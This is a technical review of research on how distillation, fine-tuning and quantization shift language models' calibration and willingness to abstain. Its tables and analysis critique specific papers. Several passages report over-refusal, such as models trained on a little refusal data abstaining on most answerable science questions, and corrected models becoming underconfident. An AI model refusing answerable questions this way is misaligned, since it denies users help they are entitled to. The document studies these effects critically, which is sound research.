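These labels came from models of about Llama's size. A larger teacher would probably cause the opposite error. When Cheng and colleagues tuned Llama-2-70b-chat on its own labels, it answered 66% of the test questions, while the 7B model answered 35%. They did not test the 7B model on the larger model's labels, but if it had copied the larger model's decisions exactly, it would have attempted at least 21 of every 100 questions without reliably knowing the answer.

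### Refusals lost in distillation

The distilled Llama model in *AbstentionBench* had also learned to reason at length, so distillation alone may not explain why it abstained less. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, used a better control. He trained small models on a teacher's responses to 51,760 general prompts, and trained copies of the same models on human-written responses to those prompts. Any difference between the two sets of models should come from the teacher's responses.

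The test was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Each question offers two people and an "unknown" option. In half the questions, the context gives no basis for choosing a person, so "unknown" is correct. The table shows how often the original model chose "unknown" on these questions, and in what share of those cases the model chose a person after training. Ranges cover three training runs.

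| Student | Teacher | Original refusal rate | Refusals lost, human responses | Refusals lost, teacher's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 77% | 6.1–10.4% | 9.8–14.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Mistral-7B | 5% | 13.5–25.5% | 19.0–27.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | OLMo-2-7B | 19% | 71.3–72.9% | 72.1–80.0% |

The results for Gemma and Phi are the most informative because their refusals were stable. When Rath reran the original models with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of Gemma's and Phi's refusals turned into stereotyped answers, compared with 14.5% for SmolLM2 and 27% for OLMo. Much of the apparent loss of refusals in SmolLM2 and OLMo is therefore sampling noise.

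Because the questions are unanswerable, the lost refusals suggest a weaker tendency to abstain. The training responses contained almost no refusals, and both kinds of training reduced Gemma's refusals, distillation by a few points more. Gemma still kept at least 85% of its refusals, and the loss was much smaller than in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

Adding refusals to the training data also taught the model to abstain on answerable questions. Rath fine-tuned SmolLM2 on data in which 1–7% of the examples were ambiguous BBQ questions with "unknown" as the answer, then tested it on science questions that all had correct answers, with "Cannot be determined" added to the options. The model chose that option on 63–95% of the questions, compared with 14% for the original model and 4% for the model distilled from Mistral. Without that option, its accuracy was 68–77%, close to the original 76%,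 so it had kept most of its knowledge but usually abstained when given the option.

Pairing each ambiguous question with an answerable version did not teach the model to tell them apart. When the training data used a teacher's responses, the model chose "Cannot be determined" on 98.6% of the science questions, and its accuracy without that option fell to 34%. A smaller share of paired examples reduced over-refusal but did not eliminate it. When they made up 0.5% of the data, the model abstained on 39% of a harder set of science questions, compared with 7% for the original model.

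These results may not carry over to models that answer in free text. When Rath gave the BBQ questions without options, no distilled model refused more than 5.5% of them. The experiments concern unanswerable questions, so they also don't show whether students learn to refuse questions about facts that only their teachers know.

### Confidence copied from a larger teacher

For threshold policies, the main question is whether a student's confidence matches its own accuracy. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (Brown and Russell, 2026) distilled Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct into DeBERTa-v3-base, a classifier with 86 million parameters, using algebra problems with five answer options. Ordinary distillation trained the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to the options.

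Brown and Russell also trained a probe to predict the correct option from the teacher's internal activations, then trained a student to match the probe's probabilities.

| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 points |
| Student taught by the teacher | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 points |
| Probe on the teacher's activations | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 points |
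| Student taught by the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 points |

The ordinary student was badly overconfident, though less so than its teacher. Training on the probe's targets removed most of the student's overconfidence and slightly raised its accuracy. These targets may have helped partly because the probe learned from the correct answers. A student trained on the correct answers alone reached 29.3% accuracy, but Brown and Russell do not report its confidence, so it's unclear how much the probe itself improved calibration.

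Random guessing would score 20% on these questions, so even the better-calibrated student should refuse to answer most of them if a wrong answer is much worse than a refusal. Its small overconfidence gap also doesn't show how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

Another approach is to correct the teacher's probabilities first. In *Trust the Uncertain Teacher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the researchers retrain the teacher to be less certain on questions it finds difficult. If its top choice is still wrong, they move some of that choice's probability to the correct one. The amount moved is

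δ = min(η × p_wrong, m × (p_wrong − p_right)),

where η and m limit the correction. They used 0.5 and 0.7. If the teacher gives 0.8 to a wrong choice and 0.1 to the right one, δ is the smaller of 0.40 and 0.49. The student's target becomes 0.4 for the wrong choice and 0.5 for the right one. Kim and colleagues report more accurate and better-calibrated students, but they tested only small text classifiers from the BERT family.

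A student distilled from a calibrated teacher may still be miscalibrated, because it may copy the teacher's confidence without matching its accuracy. This is the single-question version of the calibration-transfer gap that Lin and colleagues define for agents. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) shows a case in which a large teacher's calibration did not carry over to its student.

### Training on a single response

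Many developers distil from written responses because they can't see the teacher's probabilities. They often sample only one response to each prompt, which hides how uncertain the teacher was. Suppose a teacher gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. If the sampled response is A, the training data won't include B, and a student that memorises the example will almost always answer A.

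This can make an abstention policy ineffective if it relies on agreement among samples. If the system answers only when at least eight of ten samples agree, it would answer this question about 18% of the time with the teacher and nearly always with the student.

Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that training on single responses made each student's distribution of answers too narrow. Students trained separately from the same teacher also differed considerably, because each saw different responses by chance. One student may therefore be consistently sure of A and another of B, and sampling either one repeatedly would not reveal the disagreement.

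Their main remedy is to average k teacher responses, which divides the variance of the noise by k. In the example with answers A and B, the variance falls from 0.24 with one response to 0.03 with eight. They also propose weighting the teacher's and student's estimates by how precise each is. They report that these corrections reduced noise and hallucination in language models.

For language models, Cui and Pei measured how similar the responses were in meaning. This doesn't test whether confidence matched accuracy, and narrow answers are not necessarily overconfident. Their results do show that distillation can change sampling-based scores, so a threshold fitted on the teacher needs checking on the student.

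The training objective also affects calibration. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher scores each word, so the student trains on its own mistakes. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares several on-policy objectives on maths problems. The objective it proposes produced higher accuracy and a lower ECE than the standard one.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

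In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied two distillation methods in which the teacher is a copy of the student. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees extra information, such as a correct solution. SDFT takes this information from worked examples in a dataset, and SDPO takes it from the model's own successful attempts. Both train the student to match the teacher's word probabilities, including those for a confidence figure at the end of each response.

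The teacher has good reason to be confident because it has seen the solution. The student learns to sound equally confident without it. Zhang and colleagues formalise this with three propositions. Let X be the question, Z the extra information, and R equal 1 if the answer is correct. The chances of success without and with the extra information are

μ(X) = P(R = 1 | X) and μ_T(X, Z) = P(R = 1 | X, Z).

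If Z carries information about R that X does not, no function of X alone can always equal μ_T(X, Z). The student's estimate with the lowest mean squared error is its own success rate, μ(X), which still leaves an error of E[Var(μ_T(X, Z) | X)] > 0.

**Entropy collapse.** Let A be the response. If Z carries information about A, the teacher's responses vary less:

H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X) < H(A | X),

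where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is the information that Z adds. Zhang and colleagues argue that matching this narrower distribution forces the student to become artificially certain.

**Optimism bias.** Developers choose extra information that helps. If it never lowers the teacher's average chance of success on a question and raises it on some questions, then

E[μ_T(X, Z) − μ(X)] > 0,

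so the student's target is too high on average.

The propositions support a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. The information gap does not imply overconfidence, because a student that learned the best estimate would be perfectly calibrated. The entropy result describes the teacher and doesn't always hold for the student. Suppose the extra information leads the teacher to give answer A a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, and B the rest. The teacher is fairly certain each time, but the student minimises its average loss by giving A and B 0.5 each. The optimism result is sound but follows almost directly from its assumption. None of the three propositions compares the student with the same model before training, so they can't show that distillation makes overconfidence worse.

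Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tool use, which requires choosing the right software function and inputs. Each cell gives mean stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Before distillation | SDFT | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 89.7 − 31.0 = 58.7 | 97.2 − 49.1 = 48.1 | 93.5 − 80.6 = 12.9 |
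| Qwen, tool use | 97.1 − 64.7 = 32.4 | 99.6 − 67.6 = 32.0 | 97.3 − 66.2 = 31.1 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 83.1 − 33.8 = 49.3 | 88.2 − 45.2 = 43.0 | 94.9 − 63.0 = 31.9 |
| Olmo, tool use | 91.1 − 54.4 = 36.7 | 98.1 − 67.6 = 30.5 | 98.5 − 68.0 = 30.5 |

In all eight comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, mean confidence rose after distillation, but accuracy rose more, so the overconfidence gap shrank. ECE also fell in all eight. These results contradict their conclusion that distillation systematically worsens overconfidence and widens the gap. The models were severely overconfident before distillation and remained so afterwards, mostly to a lesser degree.

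The claim holds up better on tasks outside the training data. After SDFT on one task, the gap on the other task widened for both models, whichever task was used for training. It grew from 49 to 57 points for Olmo on chemistry, but by less than a point in the other three cases. SDFT may improve accuracy only on the task used for training but raise confidence on other tasks too.

Distillation can also make stated confidence less useful for choosing which questions to refuse. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen on tool use, this rate fell from 0.396 to 0.085 after SDFT because the model gave almost every answer the same confidence. The rate also fell for Olmo on chemistry, but it rose in the other two SDFT comparisons and in all four SDPO comparisons.

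### Using the student's own success rate

CaOPD, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's measured success rate:

1. Let the student attempt a question K times without the extra information, and check each answer.
2. Calculate the share that are correct, (1/K) × ΣR.
3. Take one of the student's responses and replace its stated confidence with this share.
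4. Make the same replacement in the information that the teacher sees.
5. Train the student to match the teacher as before.

If the student solves a question in two of eight attempts, it learns to state a confidence of 0.25 while still learning from the teacher's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues repeat the attempts during training, so the confidence target rises as the student improves. In their tests, eight attempts worked well, but the student stayed overconfident with four or fewer.

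The table gives accuracy and ECE with and without CaOPD.

| Model and task | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD | SDPO | SDPO with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 49.1%, 0.486 | 50.0%, 0.266 | 80.6%, 0.157 | 80.3%, 0.141 |
| Qwen, tool use | 67.6%, 0.321 | 70.6%, 0.228 | 66.2%, 0.298 | 70.9%, 0.133 |
| Olmo, chemistry | 45.2%, 0.429 | 44.8%, 0.176 | 63.0%, 0.286 | 64.0%, 0.241 |
| Olmo, tool use | 67.6%, 0.304 | 72.1%, 0.177 | 68.0%, 0.314 | 67.6%, 0.180 |

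Calibration improved in every comparison, with little or no loss of accuracy. The apparent accuracy gains on tool use are weak evidence because the test set probably has only 68 tasks, so a gain of 3 points is two tasks. We infer this size from the SDFT figures, which are all multiples of 1/68.

Part of the improvement may come from removing a misleading number, a simpler cause than the one the theory describes. In the SDFT example that Zhang and colleagues print, the worked solution shown to the teacher ends with "Confidence: 1.0". The teacher could copy that number regardless of how useful the solution was. CaOPD replaces the number, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing it from the effect of better information.

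CaOPD sometimes overcorrected, leaving models underconfident. After SDFT with CaOPD, Qwen's mean confidence on chemistry was 38%, but its accuracy was 50%. In a separate comparison, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had a mean confidence of about 30% and an accuracy of about 58%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as faithfully reflecting the model's limits, but if such a model abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, it could refuse many questions it would answer correctly.

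The method needs a way to check answers. Where none exists, Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how often the student's attempts agree with an answer from the better-informed teacher. With SDFT on Qwen, using this measure instead of checking answers raised ECE only slightly, from 0.266 to 0.271 on chemistry and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use.

### What happens after a second round

Zhang and colleagues also trained the models on one task and then the other. The table gives ECE on chemistry.

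| Training | Qwen, SDFT | Qwen, CaOPD | Olmo, SDFT | Olmo, CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry only | 0.486 | 0.266 | 0.429 | 0.176 |
| Tool use only | 0.599 | 0.358 | 0.574 | 0.371 |
| Tool use, then chemistry | 0.513 | 0.126 | 0.500 | 0.147 |

Before distillation, ECE was 0.587 for Qwen and 0.492 for Olmo. After both rounds of distillation, Qwen's ECE was 0.513 with SDFT and 0.126 with CaOPD, at similar accuracies (46.2% and 48.6%). Zhang and colleagues call the SDFT result "calibration forgetting" and conclude that CaOPD prevents it. But Qwen had little calibration to lose, since its ECE was 0.587 before distillation and only slightly below 0.513 after chemistry training alone.

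The test also used the task that the models had trained on last, as did the test in the opposite order, so neither measured forgetting. That would require testing the models on the first task again after the second round. CaOPD was active in both rounds, so its good result shows that confidence can be refitted during further training. It doesn't show whether a calibrated model would stay calibrated through a later round of ordinary distillation, which a developer who fits a policy once and then keeps training would need to know.

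The models in these tests had no option to abstain, so the results apply directly only to policies that use stated confidence. Because distillation raised mean confidence on the practised tasks, a threshold set before distillation would probably allow more answers. More of those answers would be correct, so the error rate could rise or fall.

*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) uses self-distillation to train abstention. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with a prompt that leads it to abstain when a question lacks necessary information, and the student learns to behave the same way without the prompt. The method needs no correct answers or answerability labels, and training on a single example changed when a reasoning model abstained. The teacher is given an instruction rather than a solution, so the student learns to abstain on the same questions as a model with the same knowledge. The teacher's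 decisions about when to abstain can still become outdated, since it is frozen and does not learn what the student learns later.

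## Experiments on quantization

Quantization usually disturbs a model's confidence less than further training does. Storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 16 mainly affects questions the model was already unsure about, and storing them at 8 bits has less effect. Very small models are affected more. Nearly all of this evidence is about confidence scores, and few experiments count abstentions before and after quantization.

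### How rounding pushes a score across a threshold

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, simulate the simplest method, rounding to the nearest level. It splits the weights into groups, often of 128, and allows each group only 2ᵇ evenly spaced values, where b is the number of bits:

step = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

rounded weight = min + step × round((w − min) / step).

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. 4-bit quantization allows 16 levels, 0.05 apart, so a weight of 0.12 is rounded to 0.10. 8-bit quantization allows 256 levels, about 0.003 apart, so the same weight is rounded to 0.1206. Each error is small, but every output depends on many weights, so the model's raw scores (logits) for the possible answers all move slightly.

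Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, treat this movement as random noise. If one option leads another by a margin m and the noise has standard deviation σ, the decision flips with probability

Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They studied reward models, which score responses so that a system can pick the better one. The formula also gives the chance that a confidence score crosses an abstention threshold, if m is the distance from the threshold.

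Take a question with two possible answers and a threshold of 0.75, which corresponds to a logit gap of 1.10. If rounding adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the gap, the chances of falling below the threshold are:

| Confidence before rounding | Logit gap | Distance from threshold | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 29% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.29 | 7.5% |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.64 | 0.07% |
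| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.10 | almost zero |

Questions just below the threshold can also move above it. Most of these crossings lose few points if the confidence was calibrated. With a penalty of 3 points per error, which corresponds to a 75% threshold, answering a question with a 77% chance of success earns an average of 0.77 − 0.23 × 3 = 0.08 points, so abstaining by mistake loses only 0.08 points on average.

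In all 30 of Shewale and colleagues' tests on reward models, at least 89% of the decisions that flipped had a margin below 2σ. The formula overestimated the number of flips in all of these tests, typically by 20–45%. For language models acting as judges, it underestimated the number in two of six tests. For Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, some from margins of 3σ to 5σ. Language models may therefore cross a threshold from further away than the example suggests.

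Rounding may also shrink margins systematically. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) describes a proposal by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) that margins shrink roughly in proportion to their size. Shrinking the margin by 10% would lower a confidence of 0.77 to just under 0.75, so the system would abstain. Noise causes both over-refusal and under-refusal, but shrinkage by itself causes only over-refusal, which a lower threshold could largely undo. Shewale and colleagues also observed shrinkage, but allowing for it did not help them predict which decisions would flip.

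Small models make a larger share of their decisions by margins narrow enough for noise to reverse. In one family of reward models, the share of decisions with a margin below 2σ fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 7.0% at 8 billion. Khan and T tested quantized copies of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 6-bit copy answered 15.8% of the questions differently from the 8-bit copy, though accuracy stayed near 50%. The 4-bit copy answered 50.6% differently from the 8-bit copy, and accuracy fell to 36.8%. Quantization methods that compensate for rounding errors should do less damage.

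### Confidence and calibration at 4 bits

In an early study of this question, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) quantized 13 models to 4 bits with GPTQ, a method that uses sample text to limit rounding errors. The models were five BLOOM models, six OPT models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B, and they ranged from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The six tests covered reading comprehension, elementary science and everyday reasoning.

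They conclude that, overall, quantization increases calibration error. For LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, the error rose from 37.8% to 41.9%. But it fell in some other cases. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, it fell by 2.9 points for the smallest BLOOM model and 3.5 points for the smallest OPT model. Both had been overconfident, and quantization lowered their confidence.

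The effect on a fixed threshold would vary just as much. LLaMA-7B's mean confidence on BoolQ fell from 75.8% to 69.0%, so with a threshold of 0.7 the model could reject many answers it used to accept. On HellaSwag, its mean confidence fell only from 96.8% to 96.5%. The four models with about 7 billion parameters were around 95% confident in their wrong answers on HellaSwag both before and after quantization, so quantization was not the main cause of their overconfidence.

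Proskurina and colleagues also grouped answers by the original model's confidence and found that quantization changed confidence most where it was low. This is partly because the same change in logits moves a middling probability more than a high one. Adding 0.2 to a logit gap raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.55, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.96. But *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found a similar pattern in the answers themselves, which were most likely to change when they scored only slightly above the next-best option. Wrong answers also changed more often than correct ones. A system with a high confidence threshold would already abstain on many of these questions.

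Later results differ by model family. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, tested five models at 4 and 8 bits on five tasks with one-word answers. At lower precision, calibration error stayed level or rose for two Qwen2.5 models and tended to fall for Mistral-7B. Llama-2-7B had mixed results at 4 bits but was consistently better calibrated at 8 bits. Singh and Sajjad call the overall effect on calibration "generally minor".

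The largest reported drop in confidence was 13%, for the 4-bit Llama-2-7B on detecting toxic comments. Its accuracy on that task fell by 14%. Lower confidence is appropriate when accuracy falls, because the model makes more errors and should abstain more often.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, found a more consistent decline. They quantized Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits with two methods, then tested them on science and everyday-knowledge questions. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct, and also as a figure the model stated. Using two error measures, they found that error rose in 41 of 48 comparisons.

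Most of the increases were small. The median change was a rise of 2.6% relative to the original error, and no change for Mistral exceeded 3%. The largest rises were 48% for Llama and 36% for Qwen. Neither error measure, the Brier score or what is effectively the mean absolute gap between confidence and outcome, isolates calibration. A model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. If both figures fall to 65%, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score rises to about 0.23.

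Zhong and colleagues then tried to repair the quantized models without changing their weights. They placed 256 trainable vectors before each input and trained them to predict whether the model's own answers were correct. The error fell in 38 of the 48 comparisons. However, the mean absolute gap for Qwen's "yes" probability rose by 40–53%.

The repair probably did more than reverse the effects of quantization. It reduced Mistral's errors by 7–46%, but quantization had changed them by no more than 3%. Training on labelled answers might therefore improve the original models just as much.

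In a separate comparison on Mistral, the method usually beat temperature scaling, which divides logits by a constant. This was a weak baseline, since its scores were almost the same as those of a model that always states 50% confidence. Khan and T had more success with a simple correction to the confidence of the 8-bit Qwen3-0.6B, which reduced ECE from 0.181 to 0.032.

### Confidence in different subjects

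A single abstention threshold for every subject could fail if quantization affects some subjects more than others. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) compared 5-bit and 16-bit versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions, using the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the confidence score.

Cacioli used two measures of how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures the separation directly. The M-ratio divides an estimate of the separation (meta-d′) by an estimate of how well the model answers the questions (d′). A ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as expected from the model's performance.

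| Subject | Questions | M-ratio, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 847 | 1.54 | 0.61 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| History | 956 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.672 | 0.669 |
| Geography | 581 | 0.80 | 1.21 | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| Science | 616 | 1.44 | 1.35 | 0.643 | 0.619 |

After quantization, arts fell from first to last among the subjects ranked by M-ratio, but the ranking by AUROC did not change, and no subject's AUROC moved by more than 0.04. Cacioli concludes that quantization changes the M-ratio mainly through d′ and leaves the underlying ability to separate right from wrong answers stable.

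The change in the M-ratio could also be mostly noise. In Cacioli's earlier test of the same model, also at 5 bits but on different questions, science had the lowest M-ratio, at 0.79. In the new test at 5 bits, it had the highest, at 1.35, so the order can change even when the precision stays the same. The model also sampled its answers with some randomness, which adds to the noise.

Cacioli did not test a shared threshold, and neither measure is enough to determine how one would perform. If quantization lowered every history score by the same amount and left the science scores unchanged, each subject's AUROC would stay the same, but a model using a shared threshold would refuse more history questions. A test for this would need to measure the answer rate and the accuracy of accepted answers in each subject, using the same threshold before and after quantization.

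### Counting abstentions

These calibration studies all measure confidence scores, and none lets the model itself abstain. Published counts of "I don't know" responses before and after quantization are hard to find, if any exist. The closest substitute comes from Blagojevich and Sunderland, who tested Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion), two models that choose from fixed lists of options.

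In one test, CLINC150, a model must identify what a user wants. When a request matches none of the listed purposes, the correct choice is "out of scope", which resembles abstaining on an unanswerable question. The share of these requests that Clef-flash recognized fell by 0.66 percentage points after 8-bit quantization, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 1.33 points.

The two 4-bit versions showed no measurable overall fall, but they changed 2.0–2.6% of individual decisions on out-of-scope requests, compared with 0.2% on other requests. These changes largely cancelled out.

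Across all 31,275 questions, quantization barely changed calibration. Clef's ECE was 0.025 before quantization and 0.023–0.024 at 4 bits, while Clef-flash's stayed between 0.034 and 0.037. Quantization had a larger effect on individual answers. In the more damaging 4-bit format, Clef-flash lost 769 correct answers and gained 472, so the knowledge boundary moved for about 4% of the questions.

Most of the answers that changed had low confidence before quantization. In the same format, about 24% of Clef-flash's answers changed when the original model's confidence was below 0.7, compared with less than 1% of the others. When the researchers passed the least certain 17–18% of questions to the unquantized model, 99.5–99.7% of the final decisions matched that model's own. Abstaining on uncertain questions should similarly filter out many of the changes. Some changes aren't caused by rounding, since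 restarting the server alone altered up to 0.9% of decisions in a smaller test.

Quantization can make a specific error more common while barely changing overall task success. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models that use software tools to help telephone customers. After 4-bit quantization, the share of Gemma-4-31B's tool calls that named a tool outside its list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Its task success fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, because it could recover from failed calls. Such errors rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations of model and task, and the researchers suggest that quantization mainly changes decisions that were already close.

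Abstentions could change in the same lopsided way. If a model narrowly abstains on many more questions than it narrowly answers, random noise will turn more abstentions into answers than answers into abstentions. Quantization may also weaken other trained behaviour, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found for safety in *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*. But refusing harmful requests and admitting ignorance may depend on different parts of a model.

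### Quantization compared with further training

The largest effects of further training are much bigger than most reported effects of quantization. The examples below come from different models and tests, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clef, 4-bit quantization | ECE | 0.025 | 0.023–0.024 |
| LLaMA-7B, 4-bit quantization | Calibration error on HellaSwag | 0.378 | 0.419 |
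| GPT-4, post-training | ECE on part of MMLU | 0.007 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RLVR on maths | Unanswerable UMWP problems refused | 30% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, distillation from DeepSeek R1 | Recall on *AbstentionBench* | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Quantization plausibly shifts abstention behavior less than further training does, because rounding doesn't teach a model new facts or reward guessing. The shift can still be large if the model is very small or the rounding is coarse.

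Cacioli also fine-tuned the 16-bit version on 651 science examples that encouraged confidence in correct answers, making this a rare experiment that tested both quantization and fine-tuning on the same model. The largest change in meta-d′ in any subject was 0.32 for both. However, the fine-tuning figure, which is for history, had a 90% interval from −0.05 to +0.54, so the test was too imprecise to tell whether one changes the model's confidence more than the other.

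## Evidence from inside the model: is the knowledge boundary lost or only unexpressed?

When a model stops abstaining after further training, it may have lost the internal distinction between questions it can and cannot answer, or the distinction may survive in its activations without leading to a refusal. A developer would have to teach a lost distinction again, but a small correction or an external monitor might be enough if it survives. Most tests of model internals favour the second explanation, but they use unanswerable questions, so they provide little evidence on whether a model's activations still reflect its knowledge boundary after that boundary has moved.

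### How researchers transfer a probe

The main test applies a probe trained on the old model to the new one:

1. Choose a layer of the old model and a position in the text, such as the last word of the question. Record the activations there for a few hundred labelled questions. Each question yields a vector x of a few thousand numbers.
2. Fit a linear classifier, score = w · x + b, choosing w and b so that answerable questions get high scores and unanswerable ones get low scores.
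3. Check the classifier on questions it was not trained on.
4. Keep w and b fixed, record the new model's activations at the same layer and position, and score those.

If the frozen probe still separates the two groups, the new model encodes the information in nearly the same form. If it fails but a fresh probe trained on the new model succeeds, the information is still there in a different form. If both fail, the information may be gone, or it may be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

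Researchers usually report AUROC, which can stay high even when an old threshold on the probe's score no longer works.

A probe's successful transfer doesn't show that the information it detects affects whether the model answers. The probe may also have learned the wording of the questions. If all the unanswerable questions mention the year 2025, a probe that detects "2025" will work on almost any version of the model. A classifier trained only on the text of the questions is a useful control.

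### Signs that the distinction survives

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, make the most direct case that a fine-tuned model still represents its knowledge boundary but doesn't express it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and the model became much less likely to admit ignorance. They then tested probes on FalseQA, which contains questions with false premises. Probes trained on the fine-tuned model separated answerable from unanswerable questions well at every layer. Probes trained on the original model also kept a high AUROC when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model.

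Shi and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned model on "I don't know" examples, and its honesty scores recovered substantially within 60 training steps. They infer that the model had kept the distinction between what it knew and what it didn't, since learning it from scratch would probably have taken longer.

The quick recovery is weaker evidence than the probes. The same kind of training on 5,000 examples raised the model's average F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions from 52 to 71 over five benchmarks. But the gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions grew only from 31 to 33 percentage points, so the training mostly made the model refuse more questions of both kinds. That can raise F1 on its own, since a model that refused everything would score 67 on a test with equal numbers of each. A model can learn to refuse more often in a few training steps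 whether or not its internal state distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't.

*AbstentionOPSD* offers a different kind of evidence, drawn from the written reasoning of the model Qwen3-4B on 404 unanswerable questions. One question asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call and gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the rate before it. The model's reasoning mentioned the flaw in nearly four in five of the questions. In 42.7% of those cases, or about a third of all the unanswerable questions, the model still gave an unsupported answer. These cases account for roughly three fifths of its failures, since it failed on 53% of the questions overall.

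After ten steps of self-distillation on a single example, the rate at which the model ignored flaws it had noted fell to 4.5%. Probes trained on the original model still separated solvable from unanswerable problems, with an average AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.957 before self-distillation. They did equally well on pairs of problems that differed only in the missing premise, so they are less likely to have relied on general differences in wording.

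This shows that abstention can change greatly while the internal signal stays the same, but it doesn't show that the signal survives heavier training. The ten steps barely altered the activations, so a frozen probe was likely to keep working. The steps also repaired abstention rather than damaging it.

### Evidence from harmful requests

The largest probe-transfer studies cover much heavier training, but they concern harmful requests, so they apply to abstention only by analogy. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four pretrained models to recognise unsafe requests, then applied them to the reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from the same four. DeepSeek's distillation used 800,000 training examples.

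The test set, XSTest, uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". A model's safety direction runs from its average activation for safe requests to its average for unsafe ones. The rotation in the table is the angle between the old and new models' safety directions.

| Pretrained model | AUROC on pretrained model | AUROC on distilled model | Rotation |
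|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° |

A rotation of about 30° lowers the old probe's AUROC only slightly because the probe uses only the part of each activation that lies along w. If the two classes form equal round clouds and nothing else changes, a rotation of θ multiplies the distance between them along w by cos θ. With distance measured in standard deviations (d′), AUROC is Φ(d′ / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A new probe trained on the distilled 14B model had an AUROC of 0.923, which corresponds to a distance of 2.02. Multiplying this by cos 31.2° gives 1.72, which predicts an AUROC of about 0.89 for the old probe. Its measured AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.903.

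Some of the probes' success came from the wording of the requests. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier reached 0.728, far below the probes. On requests from other sources, the weakest probe reached only 0.669, close to the classifier's 0.640.

Tsatsos left out models trained only with reinforcement learning because their activations had hardly changed, with a cosine similarity to the originals of at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Such a small change makes it less likely that reinforcement learning erases internal distinctions wholesale, although the study did not measure any model's behaviour.

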